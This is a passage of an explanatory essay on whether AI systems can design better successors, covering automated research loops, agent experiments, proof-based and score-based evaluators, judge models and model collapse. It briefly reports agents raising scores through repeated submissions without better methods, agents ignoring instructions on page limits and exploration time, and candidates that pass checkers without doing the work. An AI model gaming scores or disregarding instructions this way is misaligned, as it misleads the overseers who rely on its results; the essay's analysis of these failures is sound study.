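The same kind of loop also works on a much smaller scale. Andrej Karpathy (2026), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the result improves and discards it otherwise, then starts again. A person can leave it running overnight. The system consists of three files, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*. One prepares the data and never changes.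 Another, about 630 lines long, contains the model and its training program, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The third contains the research strategy that the person gives the agent in plain language.

The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it was not trained on. Fewer bits mean better prediction. In one series of 83 experiments on a single chip, the agent kept 15 changes. In a larger series on eight chips, it kept 29 out of 276, according to VibeCodeHQ, a blog on AI coding. Most of the agent's ideas failed, but failures matter little when an experiment takes five minutes and nobody has to watch.

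Karpathy also used the method on nanochat, his own small language-model project, which he and others had already tuned for months. It cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that one of the improvements corrected an oversight by the human developers. The original GPT-2 took 168 hours to train, so people and better chips had already saved far more time than the method did. The method also works outside AI. Willison (2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant to make the company's template software 53 per cent faster at its main job.

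Anthropic's figures for the same sort of work look far more dramatic. The company gives each new Claude model the same test, in which it must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

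Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Google's kernel was already well optimised, which helps to explain why a capable system gained only 23 per cent there. The comparison between models is more reliable because each received the same task, and it shows a very large gain in skill within a year. The human figure of 4 times is less firm as a limit, because it covers at most one working day, and a researcher with a month might get well beyond it.

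AlphaEvolve's kernel and Anthropic's test both concern speed, and the model's learning is meant to stay the same. *A-Train* (2026) goes further by having a coding agent redesign the learning algorithm together with the code that runs it on the chips. The agent produces a specialised, reusable training program, so the work of finding and checking it can be spread over later runs. Extending the checks to training across many machines, which frontier models need, remains future work.

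The examples for architecture are less clear. The autoresearch agent changed the number of layers in its network, and Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has worked on the building blocks of neural networks but gives no figure. Neither amounts to a new kind of network such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that gains in training efficiency have come largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs of that size. An AI that could find only small changes might therefore still make much of the kind of progress that has made training more efficient.

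### Bounded loops and open-ended ones

In all these cases, people fixed the measure of success before the AI started. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this bounded self-refinement. The system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and its progress tends towards some limit. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, and no fixed external standard constrains it.

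Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted most of them by what the system improves. They counted 393 papers on the system's behaviour in use, including changes to scaffolds, 340 on training, 318 on the evaluator, and 139 on the research process itself. The remaining 60 dealt with theory, limits and safety. They also asked who validates each improvement. A person may review every change or audit the results of an automatic test, or the system may approve and apply its own changes. Nearly all the work is bounded, with a person still auditing the results.

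The survey covers a sample of the literature, classified by one person. It also leaves out work that AI companies do not publish, which may include the most advanced. However, a smaller count supports its findings. Of the 45 self-improving systems examined in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, 69 per cent work towards a target that a machine can check, and the program that makes the improvements almost always stays the same.

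The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why the boundary is awkward to draw. The agent that modifies the code gets better at doing so, which changes one part of the improver. But the benchmark and the search procedure stay fixed, so Chen and colleagues would still count the system as bounded.

In a bootloader scenario, each AI could design a better successor against tests that people wrote, so the scenario does not strictly require an open-ended loop. But a fixed benchmark stops being useful once agents solve nearly all of it, as happened with SWE-bench, and somebody then has to write a harder one. If people always do that, they still help design every later generation, however little of the work they do.

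Other researchers treat the matter as one of degree. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports a five-level scale that scientists in China proposed in September 2026. Humans do most of the development at the lower levels, and AI takes on more of its own improvement at the higher ones. The scale suits a field in which companies hand over one task to AI at a time, though a system may rank high for training code and low for choosing goals.

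### What counts as the "self"

Gemini proposes the ideas in AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve has made Gemini's training slightly faster. But Google's engineers built AlphaEvolve and train each new Gemini, so it isn't obvious what has improved itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that each automated loop replaces human judgement on one task with one signal, and that a good signal for code does not make the rest of the system able to improve itself. He expects such a system, left to its own output, to converge on the same few ideas, as a microphone too close to its loudspeaker turns any sound into a howl.

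The TrainExplorer results give this objection some support. Agents that relied on what they already knew mostly stayed with their first strategy, and they explored more widely when they had access to a library of human research. But software provided that access, and no person had to step in during the run. A system does need outside ideas, but it can get some of them by reading, as human researchers do.

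One way to answer Salvaggio is to define the "self" as the whole research system, as Burtsev does, which makes it something like an AI company. This describes current practice well, but it also makes self-improvement commonplace, since chip designers have long used computers to design faster computers. Schmidhuber also defines the self broadly, but he leaves people out. He told Schlak that robots able to operate machines and tools could build more robots like themselves and form a "civilization of machines".

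At the other extreme, the "self" is a single program that rewrites its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close, but only if the "self" leaves out the language model that does most of the system's reasoning. A stricter definition, in which a model must redesign its own weights, would also exclude an AI that trained an entirely new and better model, which is odd because that AI would have done exactly what Good described.

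For a bootloader scenario, the identity of the "self" matters less than how much of the design work would continue without people. Experiments can address this by holding one contributor fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, and progress leveled off. A company could give one team last year's model and another team the current one, then compare what they add to the next. It could also let the AI work for a while with no new instructions from its researchers. If Yang is right that people still have to choose which part the AI should improve, the AI in the second experiment would run out of useful work before it produced a successor.

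## Who supplies the new ideas, people or the machine

The most disputed premise is that a seed system can supply the ideas for its successor. Many researchers accept that AI can write code and run experiments but doubt that it can work out what is worth trying. Yang observes that people still choose which part of the software to improve.

People might make one last conceptual advance and then hand over the work to AI. That advance could be, for example, a training method that gives AI good research judgement, often called "research taste", which is the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and to recognise when to give one up. The AI might instead make the advance itself. Or the advance may be unnecessary, because AI might keep improving through small steps of a kind that agents can already find.

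A bootloader scenario is possible in all three cases, but the timing differs. If it requires a human breakthrough first, tests of today's models are of little use in predicting when it will begin. If small steps are enough, it could begin as soon as agents can do the work unsupervised.

### Deep insights or accumulated content

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated an older form of this question in late 2008, on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought intelligence rests on a fairly small number of deep insights. Human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same parts, and evolution had only a few million years to produce the differences, yet humans are vastly more capable. He inferred that a modest change in design can bring an enormous gain. A small team, or an AI working on itself, might find such a change and pull far ahead of everyone else.

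Hanson thought ability comes mostly from content, meaning the facts, skills and methods that a society builds up piece by piece. He sympathised with the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko modified its own rules of thumb around 1980 and then ran out of useful changes. Lenat concluded that such programs learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge, and he set out to have people enter common sense by hand into a database called Cyc. If that is right, a brilliant new design would still start with little content, and no single insight would make up for what was missing.

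Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. The tools were very good, but the laboratory did not get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson took this as a reason to doubt that a project which improves its own tools will get far ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had not changed the researchers' brains, which did most of the laboratory's work.

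Today's models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general network design with a simple training rule has learned law, chemistry and programming without anyone entering the facts by hand, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Lenat's. But the same network would be useless without the human writing it learns from, as Hanson's view would suggest. Hanson was arguing against a sudden explosion from a single AI, but his argument also implies that a machine could contribute ideas without great insight, by adding to a stock of small improvements.

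### Whether small steps are enough

Anthropic has recently argued that AI advances mostly through small steps. It names only two recent "eureka" ideas, the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, in which each input passes through only part of the network, and says such ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people could focus on setting directions, and each of them could steer far more work than before. That would speed up progress, but it would not be a bootloader scenario.

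Up close, the large advances also look less like single leaps. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list several that combined a new method with new data. The AlexNet image-recognition network needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and today's reasoning models needed collections of problems with checkable answers. Each advance took researchers a lot of work, with many smaller results and dead ends along the way.

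This history supports Anthropic's argument only up to a point. People had to persist through dead ends, sometimes when the latest results gave little encouragement. An agent that keeps a change only if it raises the current score might have abandoned some of these projects early. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect rapid progress on narrow, measurable goals such as efficiency, but do not think it will lead to explosive progress. They also point out that some bottlenecks become visible only after researchers remove others. For example, few people saw the importance of good practice environments for training by trial and reward until models could use them.

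Genewein and colleagues give evidence that small changes account for most gains in training efficiency. But efficiency is only one kind of progress, and nobody has measured how much of the rest depends on larger ideas.

### Agents that beat researchers on a fixed problem

The project in which Claude agents designed every experiment is some of the best evidence that AI can have useful research ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from AI safety. The problem is that people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves, and some of their corrections will be wrong. The experiment imitates this with two small models. A weak teacher labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger student has to learn from the labels. In the main test, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies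 people would prefer.

The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the teacher's performance, C is the student's performance after training on correct labels, and S is the student's performance after learning from the teacher with the new method. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's performance.

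Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, which Anthropic says cost about $22 per agent-hour. Each agent proposed its own hypotheses and experiments and shared its findings and code with the others. Several succeeded with approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", used the strong model's internal representation to find similar examples and compared their labels. It then trained the student on the half of the data that looked most trustworthy.

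The comparison makes the agents look better than they are. They worked several times as many hours as the two people, who were adjusting existing methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to raise their scores without finding a better method.

Besides the problem and the scoring, people gave each agent a different but vague research direction. When the agents had to choose for themselves, most of them chose the same few approaches, and they progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. More detailed guidance, such as a fixed workflow or a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, also held the agents back. Many of the listed ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice. The agents did better when they could run a small test of an idea before committing to it. Wen and colleagues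 therefore wonder whether research needs taste at all, or only enough variety and a good test.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but not on code. The ideas did not transfer well to large models, however. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly. Still, an idea has to work on a full-size model before it can contribute to a successor.

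A follow-up found less need for human direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. They also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. In a further comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

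This comparison also favours the agents, since their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the people could not revise their ideas after seeing them tested. The agents also relied heavily on published research. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods followed one approach from 2023. In a single trial without their literature review, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4 per cent with it. So most of the agents' ideas were well-chosen variations on other people's. In two further runs, another model rejected any proposal it rated as unoriginal. The winning methods scored well above the human ideas for novelty and did at least as well on the main measure, so the agents could depart from the literature when required to.

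In one experiment, an AI came closer to designing a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set raised the model's score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. Claude Sonnet 5's ideas could help a large, current model in this case, though they improved its behaviour and not its abilities.

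### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement more directly, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

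These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. Assuming both success rates applied to Mythos Preview, it would beat the researcher half the time only if the researcher chose badly in about two-thirds of all decisions. A good move is hard to improve on, and the judge may have thought some of the other suggestions just as good, so the 20 per cent rate does not necessarily mean the advice was bad.

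The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more useful because both models faced the same moments, although each figure is based on only 129 cases and could be off by about eight points. It suggests that models are getting better at spotting a way out of trouble. But in every session a person had already chosen the problem, and Anthropic's staff still see choosing problems as a human strength. They now have far more ideas than the company can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

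### Two research questions without a scoring rule

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents' judgement over a whole project. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the findings. The agent writes its own paper, and the original authors, who have spent months on the same question, review it as they would a conference submission.

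The study took its two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 for model use, further credit for chips, a virtual machine and open access to the internet. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

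The agents had five days, and the researchers added a sixth when both reported that their papers were not yet good enough. The researchers also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no help with the research.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. But they found that the agents had reviewed the literature well, used hundreds of hours of chip time without trouble, and started with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas. Before the experiment, most of the collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, which did not happen.

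The agents struggled when their first experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personality had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after tests on small or artificial data. It had more than four days left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

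The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human ones, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have given the problem to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did. Both agents exceeded the page limit, ignored instructions about how long to explore, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

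Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent found a real dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its entire model budget in just over two days, leaving little for the final experiments and the writing. After the pilot runs, the researchers had asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the OpenClaw scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

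Kirgis and colleagues set out most of the study's limits themselves. It covers only two papers and five runs, including the pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's ability to do AI research, so the main experiment could not use the company's strongest model. Members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into a mistaken view.

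None of this is likely to have turned good papers into bad ones, given how specific the reviewers' complaints were. The study is good evidence that these models could not carry out such a project alone in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence of a lasting barrier, because pilot runs without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers. The agents started with reasonable ideas but lacked the judgement to test them properly or start over.

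### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

A few months later, AI solved a much harder problem of a different kind. 3-SAT is the standard computer science problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every possibility for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods take fewer, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit. Their exponential time hypothesis states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs time 2ᶜⁿ.

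Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any positive c. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to present it clearly. An OpenAI model reached a similar result independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days.

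Specialists had studied the hypothesis for 27 years, so it is hard to dismiss the algorithm as a small variation on known work. Claude generated 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred long books, which is far less than a blind search through possible algorithms would need. The result is strong evidence that a conceptual leap doesn't have to come from a person.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP≠VNP, on the same day in November. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need, and theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

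### Why a proof may come more easily than a research direction

The same company's models found an algorithm that specialists had missed for decades but failed to write an acceptable conference paper. The 3-SAT result came from a later internal model, which may explain part of the difference. But the tasks also differ in ways that favour finding the algorithm.

With a conjecture, the question is already chosen and the standard for an answer is clear, so Anthropic's model did not have to decide whether 3-SAT was worth studying. The agents in the shadow evaluations also received a question, but they had to decide what evidence would answer it, and they settled for evidence that was too weak.

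A reliable check also lets a system succeed even if most of its ideas fail. Suppose one idea in a thousand is right. A system that tries 5,000 independent ideas has a better than 99 per cent chance of including a right one, and a proof checker will pick it out. Without a check, somebody has to choose one of the 5,000 and may work on it for months before learning that it was wrong. Problems whose answers can be checked reliably also make good training material. A research direction may take a year to produce results, and by then many other things have affected the outcome, so it provides far fewer and less certain lessons.

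Even with good checks, a model can give up too soon. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 other agents, which checked one another's work and found a new bound related to the problem. Claude chose all the mathematics, but a person decided to continue. That decision took no expertise, and a simple program could probably have made it. It is harder to decide whether to abandon one approach and look for another, as the agents in the shadow evaluations should have done.

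AI research lies between these cases. Trials on small models are quick, so an AI might find even a new architecture by proposing many and keeping those that learn best. The weak-to-strong agents worked in much this way, but they had trouble at full size, which shows the limits of small trials. Nobody can afford thousands of full training runs, so an AI that invents successors would need either small experiments that predict large ones well or the judgement to choose a few designs to train at full size.

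Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train AI researchers with better judgement. Their reviewers correctly rejected two bad papers but were given no good ones, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes, which models failed at for a time and then learned. That is plausible, but checking an explanation of a joke is much quicker than checking a judgement about research.

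On present evidence, the machine can supply conceptual leaps, at least where it can check them. Research judgement may still require a final human breakthrough, but the case for that has weakened over the past year. The case for progress by small steps is good for gains in efficiency but unproven for other gains.

### The case for keeping people in the research

Some researchers would rather not hand over the choice of ideas to AI even if they could. Weston and Foerster, who worked at Meta, propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people. People and AI would choose problems together, design benchmarks and experiments, and work out why something failed. Companies have put great effort into training models to write code, and Weston and Foerster want them to measure and train research collaboration skills in the same way.

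They argue that this would be faster and safer than building AI to work alone. It would be faster because people and AI are good at different things, and together should find the next large advance sooner. It would be safer because people could see and steer the work at every step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal.

The evidence is mixed on whether human ideas speed up the research. Human directions helped the weak-to-strong agents, and a researcher might have saved both projects in the shadow evaluations by telling the agents to start again. But the later study of 30 human ideas found no benefit from starting with them, and if models keep improving, people may have something to add on fewer tasks. Waiting for people could then slow the research down. The safety argument does not depend on speed, although a company that accepted the delay might fall behind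 competitors that did not.

Co-improvement could still lead to a bootloader scenario. Weston and Foerster expect that, if it succeeds, it will eventually produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. By then, people would have contributed some of the ideas and had more opportunities to influence what they were building, but they would still have to decide whether to let the system continue without them.

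## How an AI can tell that its successor is better

An AI that can produce thousands of ideas for a successor still has to find out which of them work. It needs an evaluator to score the candidates, and repeated rounds of design can improve the AI only as far as the evaluator can tell better from worse. If two candidates receive the same score, the score provides no basis for keeping the better one. If the worse candidate scores higher, it is selected and the decline is recorded as progress.

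### Proof

The strictest evaluator is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that would rely on proof alone. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever it knows about its surroundings. It also has a utility function, a formula that scores how well things are going. Its proof searcher works systematically through pairs of a proof and a program. According to Schmidhuber's later essay *2006* (2007), it continues until it finds a proof that running the paired program, which rewrites the machine's code, will increase utility. The rewrite may change anything, or even delete the proof searcher.

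This gives a very strong guarantee. The proof must show that making this rewrite now is better than continuing to search for another, so the machine does not accept a small gain that rules out a larger one. But the guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the formula. If the axioms misdescribe the world, a valid proof can still lead to a worse successor. Some helpful rewrites also cannot be proved helpful. Kurt Gödel, the logician after whom the machine is named, showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

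The search is also too long to complete. A rewrite of only 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible forms. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classifies this search as a brute-force method, which would find a superior program if one existed but is not feasible in practice.

AI models have since become very good at finding proofs without trying every possibility, as the 3-SAT algorithm showed. That makes the search less of an obstacle, but somebody still has to state the theorem. This can be done for 3-SAT because a correct answer has an exact definition. But nobody knows how to state formally that a language model with a particular set of billions of weights will do better research than its predecessor on problems nobody has posed yet, or how to describe formally what training on trillions of words does to those weights.

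An AI could still prove that parts of its successor are correct, for example that a faster kernel gives the same results as the slow one. Improvements of this kind make a system faster without making it more capable, and they may run out quickly. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to itself. It might gain 20 per cent the first time and 3 per cent the second, and after a few more passes it would gain nothing.

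### Test scores

Developers test their systems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise tests its candidate successors. A test shows how a candidate performed on a particular set of tasks. Even if nobody cheats, the result doesn't guarantee that the candidate will do as well on other work.

The 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports a test in which Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In software work, code can pass every automatic test and still be too messy to build on. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the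 work as a whole instead of letting a program score it.

Such gaps may widen as training concentrates on tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent speed-up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted and where answers are easy to check. It also says that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

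A successor can also score higher overall while getting worse at something important. Yampolskiy notes that a new version of a sorting program is easy to judge because it does one job. With a general system, a gain in one area may come with a decline in another. If a benchmark averages ten subjects, and a successor gains 2 points in nine of them and loses 10 in the last, its average rises by 0.8 points. If the tenth subject is finding faults in experiments, the successor may be a worse AI researcher than the system it replaces, and so do worse at designing the next version. Yampolskiy suggests approximating a system's intelligence with IQ tests adapted for machines, but a single overall score would conceal this loss. Testing each ability separately helps, but only if the tests cover the ability that declines.

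Even an honest score is a poor measure of the size of an improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A one-point increase could reflect a trivial gain in ability or an enormous one. A loop can still work with this limitation because it only has to rank its candidates. The limitation matters much more to anyone trying to work out whether the gains are growing or shrinking from round to round.

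### Picking the winner among many candidates

When a loop tests many candidates and keeps the highest scorer, the winner's score will also probably overstate its ability, even if the test measures the right thing. Every score contains some luck, and the highest score is likely to contain a lot of good luck.

Suppose an AI produces 100 candidate successors whose true abilities average the same as its own, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what 600 pass-or-fail tasks would produce if a candidate solves about half of them. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring candidate appears to be 5.6 points better than the current system. But true differences account for only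 a fifth of the variance in scores (1 out of 1 + 4), so that candidate's expected true gain is a fifth of 5.6, or about 1.1 points.

| Candidates | Random error in the test (points) | Apparent gain of the winner | Expected true gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Halving the error takes about four times as many test tasks, so the third row needs less than half as much testing as the second. Yet its true gain is larger and its apparent gain is smaller. An AI that can produce ideas with very little computation may do better to use its computing power to test fewer of them more thoroughly.

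The example so far is optimistic, because most changes to a well-tuned system make it worse. If the candidates are on average 2 points worse than the current system, the top scorer of 100 still appears to be 3.6 points better, but is expected to be about 0.9 points worse. Repeatedly choosing successors by such scores would make the system worse each round.

A simple remedy for this kind of error is to test the winner again on fresh tasks and keep the old system unless the advantage holds up. Retesting does not help if the test has a consistent flaw. A candidate that can pass the checker without doing the work will pass it again, and the more candidates an AI tries, the more likely it is to find one that can do this.

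### Models that judge models

No program can score a scientific paper the way programs score code, and human reviewers are slow and expensive. Developers often use another AI model as the judge, which lets them evaluate almost anything cheaply. But the judge overlooks some flaws, and a system selected by its scores will tend to exploit this. Agents can also become too capable for a fixed judge to measure their progress, as happened with SWE-bench.

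Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* by improving the judge together with the agents it judges. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. Alex Iacob explains in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that they did this work because a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve itself.

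The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains a task agent that does a job such as writing papers, an evaluator that grades the results, and a third agent that edits the code of both. During each stage of the search, called an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every task agent. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples that people have already judged, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, the best rival replaces the frozen evaluator if it scores higher on those examples. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators can't be ranked together.

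To guard against luck, the program ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate. This estimate is the 5th percentile of a distribution based on the candidate's successes and failures, so the true rate is probably higher. A candidate that has passed 80 out of 100 tests gets about 0.73 and ranks above one that has passed all three of its tests, which gets 0.47.

Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a change of evaluator can go. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true score on the human-judged examples, then

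Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

where Q is the true score. The worst case occurs when the estimate for the old evaluator is too low by η and the estimate for the new one too high by η. With estimates accurate to 3 points, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse, and such losses could in principle add up over many epochs. If the program tests every evaluator on all the examples, η is zero and each replacement is a real improvement on that set.

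The method produced better programming agents than a comparable search with a fixed evaluator. Programs can be tested automatically, so the AI reviewer only supplemented the tests. On new tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, the agent from the Red Queen search solved 82.1 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the agent from the fixed-evaluator search. The underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8 per cent with an ordinary scaffold and the same low reasoning effort. Both searches' scores match multiples of 1/28, so the test set may have had as few as 28 tasks, in which case the Red Queen agent solved only two more than the other.

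The results for scientific papers are larger but harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of the papers by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. It accepted 38.8 per cent of the Red Queen writers' papers after about the same amount of searching, and 40.5 per cent after about five times as much. But the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 1 per cent of the fixed-evaluator writer's papers and another accepting 64 per cent. No human reviewer read any of the papers, so the study doesn't show that the Red Queen writers do better science.

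The study shows how a biased judge can mislead a loop. The lenient reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues countered this by collecting the AI papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of both kinds and still agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions. However, equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI papers were as good as the human ones, which nobody checked. The method also rewarded reviewers for rejecting any good papers in the collection.

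In a third test, on proofs for olympiad problems, the Red Queen prover had the highest average mark, 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had designed for the purpose. It received full marks on fewer attempts, 48.3 per cent compared with 55.0. Both differences are within the margin of error. When Iacob and colleagues left their own grader off the panel, the average marks were almost equal.

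People still supply the fixed examples, so the limit that Iacob describes also applies to the evaluator. The writer can improve until it satisfies the best available evaluator, which can itself improve only until it matches the human judgements. The extra reward for rejecting AI papers was an attempt to get past this second limit. The approach helps most where judging is easier than doing, because a few hundred human verdicts can then guide a great deal of AI work. The Cambridge team calls its work preliminary and says that longer searches are needed to show how far it can go.

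### Training on one's own output

A loop could also train each model on text written by the previous one instead of on human examples. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why this does not lead to improvement by itself. A language model gives every possible text a probability. A successor that learns to imitate the model's output perfectly gives texts the same probabilities as the original, so it is a copy. If it learns imperfectly, it will differ from the original, but nothing makes the difference an improvement.

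Some of the differences between a model and its successor are likely to be losses. Suppose a model mentions a fact in one text out of a thousand, and its successor trains on a thousand of its texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. The successor may then never mention it, and later generations would have no way to recover it. Researchers call this decline over generations model collapse. It is most likely when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, and less likely when developers keep the original data and add to it.

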